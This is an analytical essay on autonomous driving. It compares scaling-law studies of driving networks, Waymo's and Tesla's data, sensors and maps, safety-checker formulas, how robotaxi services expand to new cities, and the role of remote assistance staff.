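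The results curved when plotted on logarithmic axes, where a pure power law relating loss to computing would give a straight line. A formula with an added constant fitted much better. The constant may be a real lower limit on loss, set by how unpredictable people are. Baniodeh and colleagues lean towards more ordinary causes, including the limited dataset. Each segment also yielded about nine examples that started only 1.5 seconds apart, so they repeated much of the same driving. The network received only a basic description of each road user, such as position, speed and size, with nothing about where a pedestrian was looking.

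Even if prediction error can't fall below a certain level, the crash rate could keep falling, because a driver who can't tell whether a cyclist will swerve can still leave more room.

The team also found that the movements of other road users in each recording were useful training data. Networks trained only on these movements still learned to predict the Waymo car's movements, but ten miles of observing others was only as useful as two to three miles of the car's own driving. All of this data came from Waymo's sensors on the same trips, so dashcam footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

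### From prediction to driving

To test whether better prediction meant better driving, the team briefly retrained each network to plan the Waymo car's path along a given route. Each network then drove the car in 30-second simulations, where some road users followed their recorded paths while networks trained to imitate people controlled the others. Ten times a second, the network driving the car generated 128 possible paths. The software picked one that resembled the rest, also taking progress into account, and drove only the first tenth of a second of it.

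Networks that had more computing power in their original training had fewer failures. But a scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. The paper gives only the combined count, so a network could have improved by matching the human's distance more closely while colliding as often as before. The team also picked the test scenes for being interesting and varied. For both reasons, the result can't be read as a crash rate. According to the paper, the range of amounts of computing power tested was also too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

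Two studies of end-to-end systems found a weaker link between prediction and driving. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network at NVIDIA on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours. The network used a front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next maneuver to produce a three-second path. The researchers measured how far the end of this path was from where the human driver had gone.

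Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the average error from 0.936 to 0.912 meters, or 2.6%. The fitted formula for the error, as a fraction of the error at 16 hours, was 0.543 + 1.358h^(−0.396), where h is hours of data. At 8,192 hours, the second term is about 0.04, so by this formula even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. The team estimated that a 1% improvement would take another 4,000 hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because a formula fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours had predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the accuracy that actually took 8,192.

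Much of this floor came from the network, not from driving. A version with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours. This supports Waymo's finding that size and data should grow together, and a plateau in one network is therefore weak evidence about what a larger one could learn.

In simulation, though, the NVIDIA system stopped improving at 256 hours of training data. On two highways with little traffic, it drove about a kilometer on average before leaving the road, and 32 times as much data didn't help. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this to a known weakness of learning by imitation. A system that drifts slightly off course reaches positions that aren't in its human examples, so it hasn't learned how to get back. The researchers tried making the training images look more like the simulator's and enlarging the part of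 the network that plans, but neither change removed the plateau.

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found prediction to be a poor guide to driving because they compared systems with different designs. That can't explain the NVIDIA team's result, since the team kept the design fixed and added data. Waymo's networks had easier input, a clean description of the scene instead of simulated camera images, and they chose among 128 paths at every step. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

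The other end-to-end study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes. It trained models on up to 4 million clips, about 30,000 hours of driving. Average path error fell in proportion to the number of clips raised to the power −0.188, so ten times the data cut it by 35%, and halving it would take about 40 times the data. In simulated versions of 100 real scenes, scores for following the route kept rising with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed beyond 200,000 clips, and the results did not follow a similar scaling law.

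| Study | Training data | Prediction | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Improved with computing, nearing a possible floor | Combined failures fell |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to 30,000 hours | Improved as a power of data | Safety gains slowed after 200,000 clips |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Improved towards a floor | No gain after 256 hours |
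| Jeon and colleagues | Up to 200 hours | Leveled off after 10,000 scenes | Leveled off after about 20,000 scenes |

(The last row describes the imitation-trained network in the probing study, which used scenes of nine seconds.)

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, describes loss on held-out recordings as a weak predictor of closed-loop success. Waymo's study is the main exception in the table, and it also used by far the most data.

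### Choosing clips instead of adding them

Developers can also change what the data contains. Zheng and colleagues picked two situations that their system handled badly and added more examples, while keeping the total at 2 million clips. Judging by the labels, one situation involves changing lanes to reach a side road and the other joining a main road or highway.

| Situation | Clips in training | Average path error |
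|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The first step increased the data by 45% in one case and 131% in the other, although the paper describes the steps as doubling and quadrupling the data. Roughly fourfold increases cut the error by a third in one case and a quarter in the other.

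Those cuts correspond to exponents of about 0.27 and 0.20, close to the 0.188 that the team found for the dataset as a whole. So the targeted clips seem to follow much the same law as random ones, and their advantage is that there are so few to begin with. Quadrupling 643 clips takes fewer than 2,000 new ones, while quadrupling 2 million takes 6 million. (With three points per situation, the exponents are rough.)

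Software can also choose which data to add. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted clips into groups, for instance by city, and used short pilot runs to estimate how much each group would raise a driving score. They modeled the gain from n clips of a group as a(1 − e^(−n/τ)), where a is the most the group can contribute and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. The software then repeatedly added a clip from whichever group had the largest predicted gain. It began with Boston and Singapore and later moved to Pittsburgh, while Las Vegas added the least.

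With 4,000 added clips, this method scored 84.3 out of 100, against 80.4 for random selection. It matched random selection with only 18% as many clips. In a smaller dataset that its makers had already selected for difficulty, 2,400 clips did as well as all 4,141. Adding the clips about which the network was most uncertain did worse than random selection, scoring only 73.5.

These savings are large, but the datasets are small. The bigger pool held about 88 hours of driving. The score rewards behavior such as staying on the road and making progress, mostly in situations a fleet encounters every day.

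Bronstein and colleagues' planner did as well when trained on a random tenth of the data as on all of it, so they concluded that simply adding data can't fix weak performance in safety-critical situations. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a larger network might have learned something from the other nine-tenths, as NVIDIA's did. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) claims that a network also gets more from additional data if it is trained to predict upcoming images as well as the path.

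### Rare cases inside the average

None of these studies measured how failures in truly rare situations change as data grows, and such failures barely affect an average error. In the NVIDIA data, 92% of the driving was lane keeping, so the overall error of 0.912 meters was close to the lane-keeping error of 0.880, even though the error was 1.543 meters on lane changes and 1.731 on turns. Lane changes, though routine for drivers, also improved more slowly with data than lane keeping did.

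In the probing study, the networks of Jeon and colleagues got better at ignoring distant vehicles when trained on more scenes, but still didn't clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. The imitation network's signal of a dangerous vehicle appeared only in the last second before a simulated collision. When the researchers edited this network's internal predictions of other vehicles, the planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases, so earlier and better predictions might have helped. But the network trained on at most 200 hours of data, about 2,000 times less than Waymo's dataset, so its results don't show what happens at Waymo's scale.

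Zheng and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence. They removed two kinds of situation from the training data: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to turn. A system trained on 50,000 clips of other driving did worse on these than on similar situations it had trained on. With 2 million clips, the gap was much smaller, and the system handled the highway obstacles better than some familiar situations. We would expect this if a learner can combine things it has met separately, which would make the long tail of rare situations much shorter. But both situations combine ordinary skills, and neither has a detail that reverses the right action, such as a construction worker's hand-held stop sign.

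If failures in rare situations do follow a power law, reducing them could take an enormous amount of data. Suppose failures fell in proportion to data^(−0.3), where the exponent is made up but within the range of those above. Halving failures would take about ten times the data, and cutting them to a tenth would take about 2,000 times. Starting from Waymo's 447,000 hours, the tenfold cut would require over 900 million hours, compared with roughly 600 million for all of Tesla's supervised driving.

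Even with perfect selection, collecting enough examples of a very rare event could take far too long. If an event occurs once every 10 million miles and a million-car fleet encounters it 1,100 times a year, the fleet could collect 600 clips of it in under seven months. At the same exponent, cutting failures on that event by 90% would require over a million clips, or more than a thousand years of collecting. Most of the improvement on events that rare would have to come from simulation or from what the software learns in other situations.

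## How much of the success comes from learning, and how much from maps, sensors and rules?

A car doesn't have to recognize an object to avoid hitting it. Suppose a horse trailer is lying on its side across a dark road, and the neural network that processes the camera images has never been trained on the underside of a trailer. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, still picks up reflections from it. A pulse that returns after 0.4 millionths of a second has bounced off something 60 meters away. If many pulses bounce off points well above the road surface, there is an obstacle ahead. The car can work this out from physics and geometry, without training on examples of overturned trailers.

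Radar uses radio waves, and the shift in their frequency gives an object's speed directly. Waymo says radar detects objects through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras. The cars still need cameras to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. Lidar picks up reflections even from an empty plastic bag, so a car that brakes for every unidentified object will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

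A high-definition map is a detailed record of a road's lanes, signals and signs, made before the car arrives. In a power cut, the car can use the map to identify a dark junction as one that normally has traffic lights, which suggests an outage. The map also helps when rain or glare hides the lane lines. But it goes out of date when a road crew moves the lanes, and the car then has to detect the change itself. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously and treats them as one more input, like a sensor, but three of its cars still drove into a construction zone on November 5.

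The last engineered part is a checker, which can reject a path that the driving network proposes. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance cameras and chips, developed one of the best-known sets of rules for this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their minimum distance behind another vehicle is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

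Here v is the car's own speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the car keeps accelerating at a until it responds and then brakes at only b. If a car is traveling at 15 meters a second (about 34 miles an hour), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 meters per second squared, it must stay 19 meters behind a vehicle moving at the same speed. For a stationary object, whether a parked van or an overturned trailer, w is zero and the distance is 33 meters.

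The formula's results can only be as accurate as the distances and speeds that the sensors supply. The formula also doesn't account for what a situation means. In a traffic break, a car could wrongly pass the patrol vehicles while keeping a safe distance from all of them, even if lidar measured their positions correctly and the map showed the correct lanes.

### Waymo's move to larger networks

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, before modern deep learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes its early software as many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. This design can lose information between models. For example, if the pedestrian detector passes only a position and a speed to the planner, the planner can't account for the fact that a woman at the curb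 is looking at her phone.

MotionLM, which Waymo researchers presented in 2023, applied the methods of language models to predicting how road users will move. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes paths as sentences in a new language whose words are small movements. A system that predicts each road user separately might predict that two cars will enter the same narrow gap at once. MotionLM can predict them jointly, so that when one car goes, the other probably waits. The network learns who yields from recorded traffic, so engineers don't have to write a rule for it. The networks in the scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues also chose movements in this way.

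In October 2024, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, spoke of "an opportunity" to build a foundation model, one large network that serves many tasks (Waymo, 2024). That month, Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo published *EMMA*, which describes a research model built on Google's Gemini. The model took in camera images and a route instruction and wrote out the car's future positions as text. *EMMA* acknowledges that the model could process only a few image frames, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

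The system Waymo described a year later in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps the additional sensors. One part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions. Another part, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

During training, corrections flow back through the whole network, as in an end-to-end system, so the perception part can learn which information is useful for planning. But the network also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The checker and the simulator use this list, which a network that maps pixels directly to steering wouldn't provide.

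The full network is too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, in which a large "teacher" network trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its behavior. For training data, Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but it now has far more driverless miles than manual ones. When its automated critic finds poor driving in the driverless miles, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the network on them.

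The learned share of this system is hard to estimate because the engineered parts also use learning. The network that proposes paths also produces high-definition maps. The checker enforces fixed limits from physics and traffic law, but it is also an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Koopman's 2018 proposal paired a learned driver with a simple conventional checker so that engineers could verify the checker thoroughly. A learned checker may catch subtler mistakes, but it is harder to verify and could fail in some of the same situations as the driver.

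### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla replaced more of its hand-written software at once. Before 2024, its networks handled perception while ordinary code made many of the driving decisions. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city driving. Tesla recently released version 15, which it has described as having roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier builds, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

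Tesla's data grew just as quickly. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Tesla's cars had driven 16.7 billion supervised miles by late October 2026, including 9.48 billion in North America in the latest twelve months. Well over half the total was therefore at most about a year old. Since Tesla's networks, methods and data all changed within a few years, its progress can't be credited to the extra miles alone.

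Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian developer Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems. Wayve mainly supplies software to carmakers, whose customers expect to drive anywhere, so a system that needs a detailed map of every street would be much harder to sell.

Waymo rejects the purest version of this approach, in which a network goes straight from sensor data to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such a network can't meet the company's safety standard across a service as large as Waymo's. Axios gives no measurements to support this, and it points out that the standards Waymo wants also favor Waymo because of its head start. Waymo trains its own network end to end too, so the disagreement is about whether a car also needs explicit representations of objects, a separate checker and more kinds of sensor.

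Tesla uses only cameras as sensors. Boshouwers writes in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Musk decided early on that lidar and radar were too expensive and unnecessary. Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must choose between them when they disagree. Critics reply that the sun can blind a camera, fog or snow can block it, and it has to estimate distances that lidar measures.

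The disagreement between sensors that Musk describes is a real engineering problem. Each added sensor brings more false alarms if the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, and can make the car miss real obstacles if it brakes only when the sensors agree. Waymo trains one network on all the sensors together so that it learns how much weight to give each one. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far worse when Waymo trained models with one or more sensors removed. That is more direct evidence than a comparison between companies, but it concerns visibility rather than safety, and it comes from a company that has already paid for the sensors.

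### Mobileye's case for separate systems

Mobileye's driverless design has two separate perception systems. One uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and lidar, and each builds a complete picture of the surroundings by itself. Mobileye hopes they will rarely fail together.

Suppose each of two systems misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours of driving. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Developers could then check each system separately with tens of thousands of hours of driving, whereas demonstrating the combined rate directly would take more than 100 million. This saving in data would come from how the combined system is built and would not require it to learn any faster.

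The saving in testing depends on the two systems failing independently. If 1% of each system's failures also affect the other, they fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Using different sensors makes some shared failures less likely, because darkness affects a camera but not lidar. It doesn't help when both systems detect everything but the software misunderstands the scene, as it might with a construction worker's hand-held stop sign. Developers also need a very large amount of driving to confirm that joint failures are as rare as they hope, which reduces the saving.

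### Tesla and Waymo as a natural experiment

Since Tesla has much more data and Waymo more sensors and maps, a comparison of the two is a rough test of what matters.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving | 18 billion miles by late November 2026 | About 20 million autonomous test miles by 2020 |
| Driverless miles | An estimated 6 million by November 24, 2026 | 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 |
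| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| High-definition maps | Not part of the design | One of the inputs |
| Driverless service | Parts of six cities in Texas and Florida, on slower streets | City streets in more regions, and freeways until November 11, 2026 |

The best-documented Tesla figure comes from the company's Robotaxi Safety Report, which counts 3.11 million driverless miles from January 22 to October 18, 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) relays the report's city totals of 2.12 million miles in Austin, 608,000 in Dallas and 226,000 in Houston, with the rest in Orlando, Tampa and Miami. The count excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where the rules still require a safety driver, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains.

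The December claim of 10 million miles is harder to use. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, describes all of those miles as driverless. But Tesla's live counter showed 3.64 million on October 25 and passed 6 million on November 24, rising by about 79,000 miles a day. Reaching 10 million by December 2, eight days later, would have taken 500,000 miles a day. A different way of counting is more likely than a sixfold jump in daily driving.

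The size of Waymo's lead depends heavily on the dates compared. Tesla had 380,000 driverless miles on July 22, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and Waymo had about 700 times as many at midsummer. Waymo's June total is only 45 times Tesla's November total. The gap in weekly miles is smaller still. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally in late October, and that Tesla had just beaten it in Austin for one week.

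Austin is the fairest place to compare Waymo and Tesla because both face the same state law, weather and local drivers there, though they may serve different streets and hours. Waymo had driven 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of June, ten times Tesla's total in mid-October. So the gap isn't just a result of Waymo operating in more cities.

The quantity of recorded driving clearly didn't decide who could run driverless cars first, but it's much harder to say what did.

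Waymo and Tesla are hard to compare because Waymo started many years earlier. Tesla reached 6 million driverless miles 17 months after opening its robotaxi service in June 2025, and Waymo's early progress was far slower. But Tesla began with years of driver-assistance work and much better AI methods than Waymo had when it started.

Waymo can put expensive equipment on a taxi that earns fares all day in a mapped area. Tesla sells cars to private buyers across many countries, so it needs cheap hardware that works almost anywhere. Cheap hardware is also why Tesla has so much data, because millions of cars would have been far harder to sell with early lidar on every roof. A comparison of the two companies therefore can't separate the effect of Tesla's lack of lidar from the effect of its abundant data.

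Companies also choose when to remove the person supervising the car. *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), from the trade blog EVXL, reports that Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it earned its commercial driverless permit there, while Tesla has logged 562 in the state since 2016. Tesla's driverless total grew sharply in the summer of 2026 after it removed safety monitors from most of its operations outside the Bay Area, according to Teslarati. Because such a decision adds driverless miles immediately, whether or not the software has improved, total driverless miles partly reflect a company's tolerance for risk.

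The companies' data also differ in quality. Waymo's recordings include lidar measurements, which make it easier to label objects and distances accurately. Tesla's supervised miles come from a much greater variety of places, but a driver may step in before the software's mistake has any consequences. Waymo argues that driverless operation exposes new situations that human supervisors might resolve without realizing it. But a driver who takes the wheel also marks a possible failure at no extra cost to Tesla, which has millions of drivers who can do this.

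Even a perfect correction for all of this would not show how much of the success comes from learning, because Waymo uses its sensors, maps, checker and cautious rollout together. A better experiment would test one company's system with and without the lidar or the map, and count the serious mistakes on the same set of rare situations.

Tesla's cars have carried passengers for millions of miles without lidar or anyone at the wheel, so some driverless service is possible without lidar or a high-definition map. Waymo claims only that several kinds of sensor are indispensable for safe operation "at scale". Tesla hasn't yet driven in enough varied conditions to test that claim. Only 113,000 of its first 3.1 million miles were in the rain, and its commercial rides stay on low-speed streets, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an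 article that AutoGuide's staff produced with AI and then edited.

Tesla's service also relies on more than learning. It has service boundaries, its staff can take control of a car remotely, and until recently it had limited hours. Tesla lets customers use similar software almost anywhere in the United States if they supervise it, but lets cars drive alone in only a few areas. This suggests that billions of miles of driving data haven't been enough by themselves to let the cars drive alone everywhere.

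### Knowledge from outside driving

Both companies' mileage totals leave out a newer source of training, the large collections of images and text used to train vision-language models. Most of this material has nothing to do with driving, and developers then train the models further on driving data. A model may have learned what a burning vehicle is, and that fire is dangerous, without a single recording of a car driving past one.

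To explain why it added a vision-language model, Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane next to it. The lidar finds no obstacle in that lane, the map shows that the lane exists, and a checker based on distances would let the car through. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo also uses the model to interpret a police officer's hand signals at the scene of a collision, another situation in which extra sensors and maps help least.

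A fast network drives the car, and a slower vision-language model adds hints about what the scene means. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. If a model takes two seconds to respond, a car going 30 miles an hour travels 27 meters in that time.

NVIDIA has tried to bring the two closer together. Its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation of what it should do and why, then produces a path to match. On difficult scenes, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path. The model took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels a little over a meter.

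That result is encouraging but modest. Accuracy here means closeness to a human driver's path, which is an unreliable guide to driving in rare situations. The comparison also measures the benefit of written reasoning, not general knowledge. To measure the benefit of general knowledge, researchers would take two identical networks, train one on general images and text, then train both on the same driving data and test them on rare situations missing from that data. A model may also write a sensible explanation and then drive differently, a problem stated in the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026).

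If general training does help, hours of driving are a poor measure of how much data a system has learned from. That would support the view that the teenager learned quickly more because of her earlier life than her 50 hours of practice. The machine still isn't an efficient learner overall, since a vision-language model needs less driving data for an unfamiliar scene because it has already trained on far more text than any person could read. But more of the data can come from outside driving. If thousands of people have already photographed and described burning cars, nobody has to wait for a fleet to meet one.

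General knowledge helps a self-driving car only if it affects the driving in time. Waymo described its vision-language model in December 2025, and eleven months later one of its cars tried to pass the patrol vehicles in a traffic break. The model may have misread the scene, or it may have interpreted the scene correctly but produced its output too late or had too little influence on the car's decision. More training on images and text might fix a misreading, but the other problems would require changing how the parts of the system work together.

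## How far do robotaxis work outside the places they were prepared for?

A company can reduce the range of rare situations its cars face, without improving how they drive, by keeping them out of the conditions where some of them occur. A robotaxi that never drives in snow doesn't have to find its lane under slush or judge whether a car sliding towards it can still steer. If it also stays off freeways, it won't encounter a traffic break or come upon a ladder in its lane while travelling at 65 miles an hour.

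Low speeds help because a car can respond safely to more situations by stopping. With a half-second response time and braking of 5 meters per second squared, a car going 30 miles an hour stops within about 25 meters. At 65 miles an hour it needs 99 meters, so it has to detect a hazard four times as far ahead.

Restricting a fleet to one part of a city helps mainly because the cars drive the same roads repeatedly. An odd five-way junction may be unlike any other in the country, but the fleet drives through it constantly, and engineers can check that the cars handle it. The restriction doesn't help with temporary hazards, such as a horse trailer lying on its side, which can turn up on any street, so the software has to handle those without preparation specific to the location.

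### One route allowed and one refused

Since November 3, 2026, Waymo has offered rides between Torrance and El Segundo, in the south of Los Angeles, but it won't take passengers to the international airport next door. Waymo is still talking to airport officials, according to the Los Angeles Times. An airport representative said last year that robotaxis would have to wait for a new passenger train, which will open in February at the earliest. The software is probably not the obstacle, since Waymo has served Phoenix's main airport for years, according to its *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025).

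Since November 11, California has barred Waymo's cars from freeways because of how they had driven. Cars travelling between Torrance and Universal Studios must therefore use surface streets, even though both places joined Waymo's network on the same day.

Permits also affect where robotaxis can operate. On August 14, Waymo announced that the California Public Utilities Commission had approved a larger service area, covering the Bay Area, Los Angeles and two other metropolitan areas (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026). Public rides in San Diego began 18 days later, so the cars there were presumably ready before the permit was granted.

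### Where the cars run now

| Date | Waymo's cities or metropolitan areas | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A few | About 50,000 |
| February 17, 2026 | 6 | Over 400,000 |
| Late October 2026 | 15 | Over 500,000 |

The earliest figures come from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, the February ride count from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and the latest figures from UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*. Between February and October, the number of cities rose two and a half times but rides rose by only about a quarter, so most passengers are probably still in the older markets. The ride figures are minimums, so actual growth may be larger. In December 2025, Waymo said it was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026.

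The number of cities can also overstate coverage, because the cars may serve only a small part of each one. Service in Nashville opened in April across about 60 of the city's roughly 500 square miles, and service in San Diego opened across about 50 square miles. The number of cities is also uncertain. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave 15 in mid-August, while Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, gave 14 on September 1, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened. The higher figure may include cities where the public couldn't yet ride.

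Waymo offered freeway rides in three areas by the end of 2025 and in five before the suspension. Public rides in snow remain mostly untested. Denver is the only one of the 15 places where heavy snow is routine, and its first winter of public rides has just begun. Waymo's newest taxi, the Ojai, has better equipment for extreme weather, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that doesn't show how well it drives on ice.

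All 15 places are in the United States. In December 2025, Waymo was preparing for service in more than 20 other cities, including Tokyo and London.

Tesla offers driverless rides on slower streets in parts of six cities. Motorhead (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Amazon's Zoox is allowed to charge for driverless rides in California, while Tesla is not.

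Baidu's Apollo Go is the Chinese service closest to Waymo in size. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a figure now over a year old. Its rival Pony.ai runs driverless taxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide, another Chinese developer, began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025, so at least one company has moved its system to a country with different roads and drivers.

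### Opening a city

Companies open a city in stages. Waymo's usual order is:

1. Staff drive the cars by hand to record lanes, signals and signs for the map.
2. The software drives with a specialist at the wheel, while engineers look for local problems such as unfamiliar signals or confusing junctions.
3. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel and carry only employees. Waymo had reached this stage at Miami's airport in December 2025.
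4. Members of the public ride, a few at first. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began letting them in gradually, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
5. The company extends the boundary. In late October, Waymo planned to add nearly 250 square miles across five regions within a week.

A company also needs depots, chargers, mechanics, cleaners and, in some states, a permit, so service in a city can start late for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drive.

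In Phoenix, Waymo took its first invited riders in April 2017, with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, three and a half years later. San Francisco took almost three years, from the first invited riders in August 2021 to June 2024, when anyone could ride. The recent cities went much faster. Waymo announced its Denver service in September 2025 and opened it to the public a year later, while Nashville took about seven months from announcement to public rides. (The starting points differ, and Waymo had tested in some cities before announcing a service.)

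### Why openings got faster

Some of this speed must come from the software, though it is harder to establish how much. The cars that arrived in Nashville already had whatever the network had learned about cyclists in Phoenix.

Waymo opened eight cities between mid-February and September 1, 2026, more than in all previous years combined. Money explains part of this pace, because a company with enough staff and cars can prepare eight cities at once even if each one takes as much work as before.

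Waymo also chose where to expand. Six of the nine places it added after mid-February are in Texas, Florida or Tennessee, which have mild winters and have generally required less of robotaxi companies than California has. The three years in San Francisco included a long dispute over permits, so comparing that city with Nashville makes the software's improvement look larger than it was.

A better measure would be how well the cars drive in their first week in a new city, before engineers change anything. If the software generalizes better than it used to, the specialist at the wheel should have to take over less often in Denver's first week than in San Francisco's, after allowing for how difficult the streets are. Better procedures and more money would shorten the schedule but not change the first-week rate of takeovers.

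### What the remote staff do

After service opens in a city, remote assistance covers some of what the preparation missed. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Nearly all said that their staff advise the vehicle, which makes the decisions itself. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers it, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

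Waymo's cars mostly send multiple-choice questions to the company's staff, according to a spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). Waymo's letter to Markey describes tasks that range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps control while it waits. Answers take seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before one arrives. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one example, a car waited to take the path a worker had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it.

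Waymo's staff don't steer the cars in traffic. They have a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose the most important figure, which is how often their cars need help. Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get. In February, it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They worked a total of about 11,800 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. The average ride lasted about 16 minutes, based on Waymo's 2025 totals of 3.8 million hours and 14 million trips.

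With only 1.8 minutes of staff time available per ride, remote workers can't be driving these cars for most of the trip, but they could still help a good deal. If each answer took 30 seconds and the staff were busy half the time, they could answer nearly two questions per ride.

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote assistance 2–4% of the time, which would be 19 to 38 seconds of a 16-minute ride. Waymo's staff could easily supply that much help. Waymo's cars may need far less help than Cruise's did, but we can't tell that from the number of workers.

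It is also hard to tell how much the rate of remote requests has changed. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no numbers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. If other sessions stayed equally common per mile, total sessions per mile fell by almost 90%. But the obstacles' share would also shrink if other sessions became more common, and Motional gave no totals.

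Requests for help can also come all at once, as they did during San Francisco's power failure in December 2025. If 500 cars sent requests at the same moment and each one took a worker 30 seconds to answer, 70 workers would need about three and a half minutes to clear the queue.

### When the advice is wrong

About half of Waymo's remote workers are in Arizona and Michigan. The rest are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licenses. Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office objects that messages take 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and the overseas centers, compared with 150 milliseconds for the American ones. The extra tenth of a second would matter if the workers were steering, but it matters much less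 when they need several seconds to look at a scene and answer.

Wrong answers from remote workers are a more serious problem. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles because its sensors detect them directly. But it most needs a remote worker when its software can't reliably interpret a situation, and then it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

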